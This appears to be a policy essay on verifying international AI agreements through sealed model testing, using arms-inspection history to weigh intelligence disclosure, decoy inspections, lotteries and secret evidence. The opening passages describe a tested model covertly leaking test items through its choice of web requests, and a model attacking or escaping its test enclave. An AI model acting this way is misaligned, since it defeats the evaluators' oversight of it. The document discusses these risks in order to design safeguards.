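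Internet access would create another leak. Suppose the tested state has trained its model to send hidden messages, and the test allows 1,000 web requests. If the model can choose between 16 harmless-looking pages each time, each request carries four bits of information. The whole run could carry 500 characters to anyone watching the traffic, enough to summarise several test items. The testers could instead put a copy of part of the web inside the enclave, but the copy would soon go out of date, and the model might do worse than it would with live access.

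Faults are also harder to notice in a sealed test. Testers normally read the record of a long run to see whether the model failed at the task or a tool crashed. If only the total score leaves the enclave, they cannot tell which happened.

The model itself may attack the enclave's software. In a cyber test, a model skilled at hacking would run alongside both parties' secrets, and OpenAI's models have already escaped from one such test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its harness or surroundings, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so catching later changes would require repeated checks. Those checks would also have to distinguish attacks on the enclave from changes the model is supposed to make to the simulated network.

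Running only the model in the enclave would solve some of these problems. The harness, tools and scorer would stay on the testing state's machines, which would exchange encrypted messages with the model. The owner couldn't read the test items and wouldn't need to inspect the simulated network, while the testers could read every reply and repair a broken tool. If the tools needed the internet, the testing state could watch the traffic and block suspicious requests.

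In return, the owner would no longer see what the testers were doing with its model. They might train their own model on its replies, or do weapons work with a version that has no safeguards. Limiting the number of replies would reduce the training risk. If each of the 500 runs in the earlier cyber example took 100 exchanges, the testers would receive 50,000 replies, about 0.3% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. The limit would do little to prevent weapons work, because the testers might need only a few good replies.

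## What an inspector's request reveals about the inspecting state's intelligence

Sealed hardware can keep test questions from the tested state, but somebody still has to tell that state which model to load. If the testing state asks for one particular model, the tested state will wonder why. Arms inspectors have long had the same problem when they ask to see a particular building.

A request to see a particular place implies that the inspector has a reason, and the details often suggest what kind of source supplied it. An inspector who asks about a large building with unusual cooling towers may have only satellite pictures, but one who asks for the third freezer in a basement laboratory has probably heard from somebody who works there. The host can then move whatever the inspector was looking for, hunt for the informant, or hide its next project from that kind of source.

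### Two sites at Yongbyon

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, began work at North Korea's nuclear centre in Yongbyon. North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, who ran the agency, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that didn't match, which meant there had to be more of both somewhere.

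A third party then told the agency about places at Yongbyon that might hold the waste. In September, two agency officials visited one of them, a building that appeared to have a single storey and contained military equipment. The agency later saw satellite pictures, taken during the building's construction, of a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that autumn showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Its layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew.

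In December, Blix tried to reassure the North Koreans that his inspectors weren't after military secrets. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), he told them that the agency only wanted to know the purpose of "the spaces under the floor". This made the request less intrusive but more revealing. The agency's officials had seen only one storey of the building, so North Korea could infer that someone had photographed it before the landscaping or spoken to a person who knew its design. The documents don't say whether North Korea drew this conclusion, though it was an obvious one.

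North Korea may also have buried the second site because of the inspectors' interest. The agency had been asking about the mismatched samples since the summer, and the burial came that autumn, which is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought would be less dramatic. When that failed, he formally requested a "special inspection" of both sites on 9 February 1993. The agency had never used this power for an undeclared site. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former agency official recalls that people had been reluctant to use special inspections because they implied suspicion.

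Later that month, the agency showed the satellite pictures to its Board of Governors in a closed session. Intelligence agencies still controlled such pictures. The pictures helped persuade the Board to back the request, but they also revealed to every government in the room how good the photography was and that it dated back to the building's construction. Blix then described what they showed to the Security Council.

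North Korea refused access, partly because the agency had used a third party's information. On 12 March, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its statement, it called the information an American fabrication, said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States", and predicted that the US would demand access to one military site after another. North Korea also cited a joint US and South Korean military exercise, and it probably had something to hide, so it is unclear how much the use of intelligence mattered. But the objection was convenient for North Korea because a state with nothing to hide could have raised it too.

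The samples also revealed an inspection method. North Korea had let inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and PNNL's speakers say it didn't realise how much laboratories could learn from the samples. It found out when the agency confronted it with the discrepancies. The method would probably work less well on a host that knew to clean the surfaces first.

### Tips for the inspectors in Iraq

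By 2003, Blix was leading the UN's search for chemical weapons, biological weapons and banned missiles in Iraq. His teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites in 11 weeks, all without notice. Some followed tips from governments. Blix (2003) explained in *Briefing of the Security Council* that intelligence agencies have to protect their sources and methods, so they need to know that inspectors will share a tip with very few people.

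One tip led inspectors to a private home containing documents about enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to sites where they found nothing banned, and Blix found even those results useful as evidence that the weapons weren't there. Inspectors averaged five inspections a day, so Iraq would often have struggled to tell which visits followed a tip and which were routine. But a visit to a private home stands out more than one to a missile factory, because inspectors have fewer routine reasons to go to a home.

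The US did not give the inspectors all the intelligence it had. In *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, Levin (2004) read into the Senate record a CIA letter that lists 105 Iraqi sites of high or medium priority. The US had shared information with the inspectors on 84 of them. Before the war, CIA director George Tenet had told Congress that the US had shared information on all of them.

The CIA said in its letter that it held back the other 21 because it had chosen the sites where inspectors were most likely to find something and hadn't wanted to send them data they already had. Levin suspected that Tenet had misstated the figure because the truth would have made it harder to end the inspections and go to war. The case is therefore good evidence that states withhold intelligence from inspectors, though not that they do it to protect sources.

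Some senior inspectors also wanted to stop sending information back to governments, so that nobody could accuse the inspectors of spying. The Institute for Science and International Security called this shortsighted, arguing that exchanges in both directions had been critical to many of the best inspections of the 1990s. A government that hears what its last tip led to can presumably give a better one next time, but it also learns about the host's facilities, which is what the host fears.

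Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies need each other because agencies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. He accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both but considers it critical to verification.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

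The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory at short notice. No member has requested one, although several have accused others of cheating. The US repeatedly accused Iran in the treaty's early years, and Cuba accused the US over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

One possible explanation is that states want to protect their sources. The convention requires a state requesting an inspection to provide the information behind its concern, and the accused state could use that information to identify who supplied it.

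Syria is a difficult case for this explanation. In April 2018, the US and its allies fired missiles at sites they linked to Syrian chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why the US hadn't requested an inspection if its intelligence was so specific. The strikes also showed Syria which sites the US knew about, so the US can't have avoided an inspection to keep that secret. It may still have wanted to avoid explaining how it knew.

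Other explanations for why nobody has used challenge inspections seem at least as plausible. Inspectors who arrive after a clean-up and find nothing would strengthen the accused state's case. A state that requests an inspection may receive a request in return. A formal request is also a serious accusation, which was another reason people avoided special inspections at the IAEA. The lack of challenge inspections fits all of these explanations, so it can't show which matters most.

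The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows a request based on data from the treaty's own sensors, on technical information that a state has gathered lawfully, or on both. The wording does not seem to allow a request based only on an informant's word. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so the request needn't identify a building.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the sensor network at about 300 stations. If many of them recorded a tremor, a request that followed it would reveal little about anyone's secret intelligence. But the treaty isn't in force, so nobody has used these rules. They also wouldn't transfer easily to AI, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, whereas a developer can finish training a dangerous model without producing any signal that both sides can see.

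### Why better secrecy can bring in more intelligence

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call the choice between using intelligence and protecting it a "disclosure dilemma". A state gains by exposing a rival's violation (the incrimination benefit) but suffers if others change their behaviour after learning what it can see (the adaptation cost). The dilemma exists only when both are present, because the state could publish what it knew if nobody could adapt, and could keep quiet if exposure brought no benefit.

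During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs taken by drones. Serbian leaders learned from them what Germany could see, and were able to dig up the mass graves and scatter the evidence. Leaving out the sensitive details might have prevented this, but when a state publishes only its conclusion, others have to trust it without seeing the evidence.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is for a state to give its intelligence only to an international body that can keep secrets. The body's experts check the intelligence, combine it with other evidence and publish a conclusion without the details. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed rules for keeping intelligence secret, and the US then gave the tribunal intelligence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have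 some procedure for confidential information.

In a statistical analysis of new data on intelligence disclosures, Carnegie and Carson (*The Disclosure Dilemma*, 2019) also find that member states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The first finding, about sharing, is more convincing than the second, about secret facilities. The agency acquired satellite pictures and much better sampling methods in the same period, and the shock of Iraq's secret weapons programme led governments to strengthen inspections generally. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of secret facilities. Better protection leads more directly to more sharing, although the shock of Iraq could also have encouraged it.

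States that supply intelligence to a trusted inspection body can also influence whom it investigates. If they report what they know about rivals but not about allies, the body will investigate the rivals more closely.

More importantly for testing, confidentiality can't hide a request from the state being inspected. The IAEA could have kept the satellite pictures secret, but it still had to tell North Korea, the state most able to adapt, which building it wanted to enter.

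### How little decoys hide

An inspector could also ask to visit several other sites so that the host can't tell which one prompted the visit, though how well this works depends on whether the host is guilty.

Suppose a host has N = 100 sites and has hidden something at one of them. Before the inspection, it thinks there is a probability p that the inspector knows which one. An inspector who knows will visit that site and k − 1 decoys. One who doesn't know picks k sites at random and has a k/N chance of including it. If the inspector turns up at the hidden site, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the inspector knew:

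p / (p + (1 − p) × k/N)

If the host starts with even odds that the inspector knows, and the inspector visits 11 sites, the probability that the inspector knows rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.11), or about 90%. The table shows the result for other numbers of inspections and for a host that starts at 10%.

| Sites inspected, out of 100 | Host starts at 50% | Host starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% |
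| 7 | 93% | 61% |
| 11 | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | 67% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 10% |

Ten decoys reduce the suspicious host's confidence only from 99% to 90%. The inspector has to visit half the country's sites to keep it at 67%. Decoys help more with a host that was confident of its secrecy, but 11 inspections still raise its suspicion from 10% to 50%.

Arms control agreements rarely allow enough inspections for this. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the US asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). With seven inspections, the suspicious host in the example would be 93% sure.

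An innocent host learns much less, because it has hidden nothing. If the list has 11 equally plausible sites, the host has only a 1 in 11 chance of guessing which one the inspector had heard about. Decoys therefore make it harder for the host to identify the source of a tip that turns out to be false.

Decoys become less useful if inspectors return. Suppose they visit the hidden site again a year later with ten new decoys. An inspector choosing at random would include the site both times only 1.2% of the time, so a host that started at even odds that the inspectors knew about the site would now be 99% sure. The inspectors would do better to reuse the same decoys.

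The host also learns something when the inspectors leave the hidden site off their list. If they always act on what they know, the omission proves that they don't know about the site. They could obscure this by sometimes ignoring their intelligence. If they included a known site half the time, the host would be 82% sure that they knew about the hidden site if it was on the list, and 36% sure if it wasn't. To reveal nothing, they would have to include a known site only 11% of the time, the same rate as if they chose sites at random.

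An ordinary reason to visit gives inspectors better cover. If half of uninformed inspectors would have picked the hidden site, perhaps because it is large and close to a reactor, a visit leaves the host only 67% sure that the inspectors knew about it, however many sites are on the list. At Yongbyon, the mismatched samples explained why the agency was looking for waste, but not why it wanted to look under one particular floor.

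### Asking for a model, a hazard or a data centre

If the US asked a Chinese company to submit an unreleased model by its internal codename, the company would know at once that someone had leaked the name or that the US had been reading its messages. An uninformed inspector could list a building by chance but would have practically no chance of naming a secret model, so under the formula the host becomes certain that the inspecting state has intelligence on it. Adding the names of ten public models to the request wouldn't hide this.

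The company could set a trap for informants by telling each of ten employees the name of a different fictitious model and waiting to see which name appeared in a request. Following Blix's view that inspectors benefit most from intelligence with more than one source would give the testing state some protection, because each invented name would reach it through only one person.

The host's reaction would also be harder to see than in a nuclear inspection. Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon could look for the waste, and satellites could photograph people covering the site. A developer can copy a model to a few disks and delete the original in an afternoon. By naming the model, the testing state might lose both its intelligence source and the chance to test the model.

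A safer request would describe a category, such as every model trained since January with more than a certain amount of computing power, and leave the tested state to list the models. If the list left out a model the testing state already knew about, the testing state would learn that its rival was hiding it, and the rival wouldn't know the omission had been noticed. But a threshold just below the computing power used to train the hidden model, or a date just before its completion, could reveal as much as naming it.

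A request to test for a single hazard can also point to an intelligence source. If the testing state has always asked about pathogens in general and suddenly wants to test whether the model helps with one toxin, the tested state may suspect that somebody in its own toxin programme has talked. The testing state can hide its interest in a particular hazard more easily than its interest in a particular model, because it can ask about 20 toxins every time. However, a guilty state will still look for its own toxin in the list, so the list protects the source only if the testing state would have included that toxin without the source's information.

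A request to visit a data centre reveals little if the site is already well known, but if it is hidden, the tested state will try to work out how its rival found it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to detect data centres without the host state's permission, with an example of how a state might evade each one. The tested state could use that list to decide what to change after a request.

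| How the testing state may have found it | What the tested state might change |
|---|---|
| Satellite pictures or heat readings | Build underground or release the heat into a lake |
| An insider | Employ fewer people and tighten secrecy |
| Electricity use | Disguise the demand or build inside a power station |
| Customs records | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Payments | Buy equipment through shell companies |

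The host may not know the inspecting state's source, but the details of the request can narrow it down. For example, a request that gives coordinates but no operator suggests a satellite, while one that names the operator but gives the wrong address suggests financial records.

Evaluators don't need to request access to a model whose weights are published, so American evaluators can follow up a tip about an open Chinese model without revealing that they received one.

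### Fixed menus, lotteries and intermediaries

The two states could agree in advance on everything that inspectors will examine. For example, every model above a certain size could be tested on the same ten hazards. The testing state would then reveal nothing through its choice of hazards after signing, because it would have no such choice to make. It could still keep the individual test items secret. The negotiations might reveal something, since a state presumably has a reason for insisting on an obscure hazard.

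According to Baker's history of nuclear inspections, some American and Soviet treaties required each side to declare its weapons and their locations, and inspectors regularly checked the declarations. These systems had no known major failures. But the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A fixed menu of declared AI models would also leave out undeclared models. The tested state could also prepare for the listed hazards and neglect or exploit the rest.

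A lottery would leave the tested state less able to prepare. The two states could number the 100 sites from 0 to 99 and choose one like this:

1. Each state secretly picks a random number from 0 to 99 and joins it to a long random string.
2. They exchange hashes of the results, which commit them to their numbers without revealing them.
3. They reveal the numbers and strings, and each checks the other's hash.
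4. They add the two numbers. The last two digits of the sum identify the site.

Neither state can steer the result if the other picks its number at random and neither can back out after seeing the other's number. The host therefore learns nothing about the inspector's intelligence, but the inspector can't use that intelligence either. Eleven draws without repeats have an 11% chance of including the hidden site. Repeating this every year for five years would raise the chance of inspecting it at least once to only 44%.

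An inspector could try to combine the methods by drawing ten sites at random and adding one from a tip. This exposes the tip if the host can see which site didn't come from the draw. If the inspector hides this by choosing all 11 sites in private, the 90% in the table applies again. Any procedure that proves to the host that the choice was random also prevents the inspector from adding a site from a tip.

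A lottery for choosing which AI models to test can select only from those the tested state has declared, so it can't find an undeclared model. It could spare inspectors from testing every declared model, and it would work well for choosing which declared data centre to visit or which hazard to test in a given year.

A neutral intermediary could act on a testing state's intelligence while hiding some information about its source. After receiving a tip, it could reject it if it were weak, look for an independent reason to ask about the same site, or wait until a routine visit provided cover. It could also conceal which government had supplied the tip, as long as several might have done so. This last benefit largely disappears between the US and China. If the intermediary served only those two, China would know that every tip about a Chinese model came from the US. North Korea blamed Washington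 even though the IAEA has many members.

Each way of hiding the testing state's interest tends to expose more of the tested state. Inspecting fifty buildings instead of one better hides which building a tip was about, but it opens 49 more to a rival. Daley warns that even summary reports on how data centres use their chips could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if an adversary combines them with satellite pictures and hiring records. He proposes letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

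For two rivals starting from nothing, the least revealing arrangement seems to be a fixed menu for declared models, with a lottery to choose among the models when there are too many to test. The inspecting state would then use intelligence only for cases the menu misses. It might get only one or two useful requests out of a good source before the tested state found the source, so it would probably save them for a model it thought dangerous enough to justify that loss.

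## Findings based on evidence the accused state cannot examine

A testing state might learn from a good source that its rival has broken a promise. If it accuses the rival, it has to decide how much evidence to show. Showing everything may expose the source, which is the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe. But if it shows little, the accused state can't answer the charge in detail and other governments can't check it.

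### How much the accused gets to see

Suppose the US accuses a Chinese company of secretly training a model to break into power grids, and its evidence is a set of emails that somebody copied inside the company. The US could give the company:

- **Nothing.** It announces only its conclusion. The company can deny the charge but has no particular claim to rebut.
- **A summary.** It says that the training took place at a certain data centre in March. The company could answer with records showing that the centre was closed that month, but it couldn't show that someone had forged or misread the emails.
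- **The evidence without its source.** It hands over the emails but not the name of the person who copied them. The company can now look for signs of forgery, or explain that the project was defensive. It still can't ask whether the person had a reason to lie.

Real accusations often mix these, because the accuser has several pieces of evidence and treats each differently. The accused state may also see more of the evidence in private than the public does.

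### Documents that Iran could not keep

From 2005, the US and other governments gave the IAEA information about what the agency called Iran's "alleged studies". These covered a uranium conversion project, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's nose cone, apparently to hold a nuclear warhead. Newspapers reported that much of the material came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran.

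The IAEA reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the information only in electronic form, and that the governments that supplied it had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. Inspectors could show Iranian officials some documents. They couldn't show them the papers that appeared to link the uranium project to the missile project, because the agency had seen those papers but didn't possess them.

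Iran called the allegations baseless and the documents fabricated. It also complained, fairly, that it couldn't assess papers nobody had shown it. But it accepted that some of the information it had seen was accurate, and said the activities had civil or conventional military purposes. Showing Iran documents had therefore narrowed part of the dispute from whether the work took place to what it was for.

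Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, urged the governments to let him share copies. In August 2009, the agency reported that their restrictions were making it harder to hold detailed discussions with Iran.

By November 2011, the agency had information from more than ten member states and had compared it with its own findings, including interviews and records of Iranian purchases. It judged the information "overall, credible", and Iran again rejected it. In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and some activities continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and the agency found no credible sign of it after 2009.

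The interviews and purchase records make this more convincing than the laptop alone would. The number of governments is harder to interpret, since several could have passed on the same file.

### A missile the US would not name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014, the US State Department publicly declared Russia "in violation" of the treaty for testing a cruise missile with a banned range, but did not name the missile.

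Russia denied the charge and complained that the US had given it too little detail to identify the missile. American officials replied that they had privately given Russia plenty of detail, including the names of companies that built the missile and the coordinates of tests. Outsiders had no way to tell who was right.

In November 2017, the White House official Christopher Ford publicly identified the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit. A year later, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the US thought Russia had hidden the violation. He said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some kinds of missile, and then flown it shorter distances from a mobile one. He didn't publish the flight data.

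In January 2019, Russia displayed the launcher and container of its 9M729 missile near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The US stayed away, rightly arguing that a static display couldn't show how far the missile flew. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and the US left the treaty in August 2019.

If the US did give Russia the test coordinates in private, withholding them from the public can't have kept them secret from Russia. It may have hidden American surveillance abilities from other countries, but it also left the public unable to judge the charge for more than three years.

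### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the US "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". He dated one to 22 June 2020 and said China had used decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that this was the first time the US had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In earlier reports, American officials had only expressed concerns.

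Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the treaty's sensors, responded the same day. He said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). But he also said the network can detect nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller or well-muffled explosion could go undetected.

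China relied on the first half of his statement. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that Floyd's words "fully" demonstrated that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He accused the US of inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the US would resume testing, so this motive is plausible. But the network can miss small explosions, so it can't rule one out.

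On 17 February, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event occurred at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. That day Floyd confirmed, in a second CTBTO (2026) statement, that the sensors had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

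The two statements are compatible, because a faint tremor needn't look like a nuclear test. However, Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says it is unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only after the US had released details. The delay let China cite the organisation as if it had detected nothing.

The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR examined the signal independently and, according to Osugi, estimated that it was equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The wave pattern could have come from an explosion, but small earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation".

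The estimate doesn't rule out a much larger explosion. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock makes an explosion appear 20 to 40 times smaller. Multiplying NORSAR's range by those factors gives 60 to 600 tonnes. A muffled test of a few hundred tonnes could therefore have produced this signal, and so could a minor earthquake.

Nobody has announced detecting radioactive material from the event, which would be direct evidence of a test. Osugi finds it unclear why the US is so confident based on the seismic data alone. Outsiders can't tell whether the US has an intercepted message or an informant that it can't reveal, or has claimed more than it knows.

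### The argument that such findings are unfair

China, Russia and Iran all had reasons to complain whether or not they were guilty. Their complaint can be set out as an argument:

1. A finding against a state is fair only if the state can challenge it.
2. A state can challenge a finding only if it can examine the evidence.
3. The accuser has refused to let it examine the evidence.
4. The finding is therefore unfair, and other states should not act on it.

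The second premise is too strong. Russia could dispute the 9M729's range without seeing any American flight data once it had the missile's name, and China could point to the public sensor network. Fairness is a matter of degree, because a state with only some of the evidence can still make a partial defence.

The conclusion also requires a further assumption, because an unfair finding can still be true. If the US secretly learned that a Chinese model was about to attack its power grid, it would be foolish to wait for a fair hearing before disconnecting the vulnerable equipment. That precaution takes nothing from China, but sanctions or a declaration that China has broken a treaty would penalize it, and an accused state has a much stronger claim to see the evidence before it is penalized.

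The first premise seems right for penalties, which leaves the accuser to explain why it refused access, or to offer something in its place.

### Protecting the source

Accusers who withhold evidence usually say that disclosing it would get an informant killed or let the accused block a method of surveillance. When the danger is serious, it can justify some unfairness, but it doesn't make the finding fair.

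The accuser decides what must stay secret, and secrecy meant to protect a source can also hide that the source is unreliable. In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had not let the CIA question. The engineer later admitted that he had made the story up. Iraq could deny having the laboratories, but it could not point out that most of the story came from one man.

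British courts have a partial remedy in some security cases: a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and challenges it on the accused's behalf. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with the accused afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that detainees must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

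Two states could copy this by letting experts from a third country see the evidence and question it. Experts whom both governments trusted would be hard to find, but they could ask how many sources the accuser has and whether anyone has questioned them directly. In the Curveball case, those questions would have raised serious doubts.

### Confirmation from somebody else

An accused state has less need to see secret evidence if another party reaches the same finding without it. NATO's members backed the American finding on the 9M729 in December 2018, and the Dutch government said that its own intelligence supported it. Confirmation from an ally's own intelligence is stronger support than an ally's statement that it read the American file and found it persuasive.

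Suppose an intelligence agency accuses a state 80% of the time when the state is guilty and 10% of the time when it is innocent. Someone who began with even odds should be about 89% sure of the state's guilt after one accusation. A second accusation, from an agency with the same record and entirely separate evidence, would raise this to more than 98%. But if the second agency only repeats the first, the figure stays at 89%.

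Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, because both agencies keep their sources secret. This is partly why Curveball's story seemed better supported than it was. Public measurements avoid the problem. NORSAR could examine the tremor in China without American permission, but couldn't settle the matter in this case.

If testers publish their methods, others can repeat their test of an AI model with published weights, so accepting the finding requires little trust in the testers. A finding about a closed model, or about how a company trained a model, requires more trust, as did the US finding that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty.

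### Whether the accused can clear itself

Accusers often reply that the accused state doesn't need to see their evidence because it can allow an inspection instead. By this argument, if Russia's missile really had a range of 480 kilometres, Russia could have let American engineers examine one and watch it fly.

This reply works best when the accusation concerns something that still exists and that inspectors can measure. Even then, the accused state might hand over a modified missile with a smaller fuel tank. The reply works much worse when the state has to prove that something never happened.

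Iraq was in that position. It had secretly destroyed most of its banned chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and couldn't document all of the destruction. By 2003 it was letting Blix's inspectors into hundreds of sites, but their failure to find weapons didn't persuade Washington that there were none. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the stockpiles were gone.

An inspection may not clear an innocent state. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the state is guilty, and an inspection would find proof 60% of the time if it were. A clean inspection then lowers the probability of guilt only to about 29%. The inspection would have to catch a guilty state about 95% of the time to bring that probability below 5%.

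Refusing an inspection is also weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Suppose guilty states refuse 90% of the time, and innocent ones refuse half the time to protect military secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to only 64%. A refusal is weaker evidence when innocent states have better reasons to refuse.

Late access may not settle an accusation. Iran let the IAEA's head visit a building at the Parchin military site in September 2015, years after inspectors first asked to see it. Satellite images had by then shown extensive construction work, and the agency reported that the changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Iran would have gained from the delay if it was guilty, but if it was innocent, it lost its best chance to prove it.

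China could not easily clear itself of the alleged nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections, but these can't begin because, according to the CTBTO, nine of the countries that must ratify the treaty have not yet done so, including China and its accuser.

Even if the treaty came into force tomorrow, an inspection might settle little. An inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across, and Floyd placed the two tremors about 59 kilometres apart, so no single area could cover both. Both positions are also well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, where the US says China carried out the test, and NORSAR doubts that anyone can locate the events precisely. Radioactive argon is one of the gases inspectors look for, but any from 2020 would have decayed long ago. Solid residue would remain underground, but inspectors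 would have to drill in the right place to find it.

China could back up its denial, for instance by releasing readings from its own seismic stations near the site, but other countries would have to trust that nobody had edited them. Osugi suggests that in future China could give notice of any planned explosion of more than 300 tonnes of TNT, as the treaty envisages, which would be more useful.

Companies that train AI models would find it even harder to prove a negative. A developer accused of having a secret model could open every data centre it owns, but the model might be on a disk somewhere else. Records made during training would help more, provided someone outside the company had stored their hashes at the time, so that the company couldn't fabricate the records after the accusation.

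### Withheld documents at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has twice had to decide what to conclude when a state withholds documents.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Britain sued Albania after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. Albania countered that the ships had violated its sovereignty. The court asked Britain for the ships' orders, known as XCU, which could have shown whether the voyage was as peaceful as Britain claimed. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The court said it could not use the refusal to reach a conclusion different from the one the events supported, and it found the voyage lawful.

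The court also had to decide how Britain could prove its case against Albania when it could not investigate on Albanian territory. It held that a state in this position should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Experts appointed by the court visited the Albanian coast and concluded that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for the deaths.

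In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the accused state, rather than the accuser, withheld documents. Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s and wanted the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council. Serbia had given the minutes to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the available copies had passages blacked out for national security reasons. The ICJ declined to request full copies, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence, particularly from the tribunal. It said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions.

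The court insisted on "fully conclusive" evidence for such a serious charge. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the missing passages would probably have shed light on the central questions, and it is hard to see how the majority could have been sure they wouldn't.

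Neither judgment supports ruling against a state on secret evidence. Britain didn't ask the judges to rely on its hidden orders, and Bosnia didn't have the hidden minutes. The cases do suggest that a state's refusal to hand over documents shouldn't count as proof against it, and that an accuser denied access to the relevant territory may rely on indirect evidence. For a hidden AI model, that evidence could include chip purchases, electricity use and the behaviour of the company's published models.

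The US and China are unlikely to take an AI dispute to the International Court of Justice. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither has accepted it for disputes in general.

### Six Chinese companies accused of copying

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's replies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses but object to "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation that breaks American companies' terms of use and gets around their access controls.

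The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had allegedly copied from and 18 that Moonshot had, along with the skills each company wanted. They put the total at billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges. They described the methods, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations". MiniMax had allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

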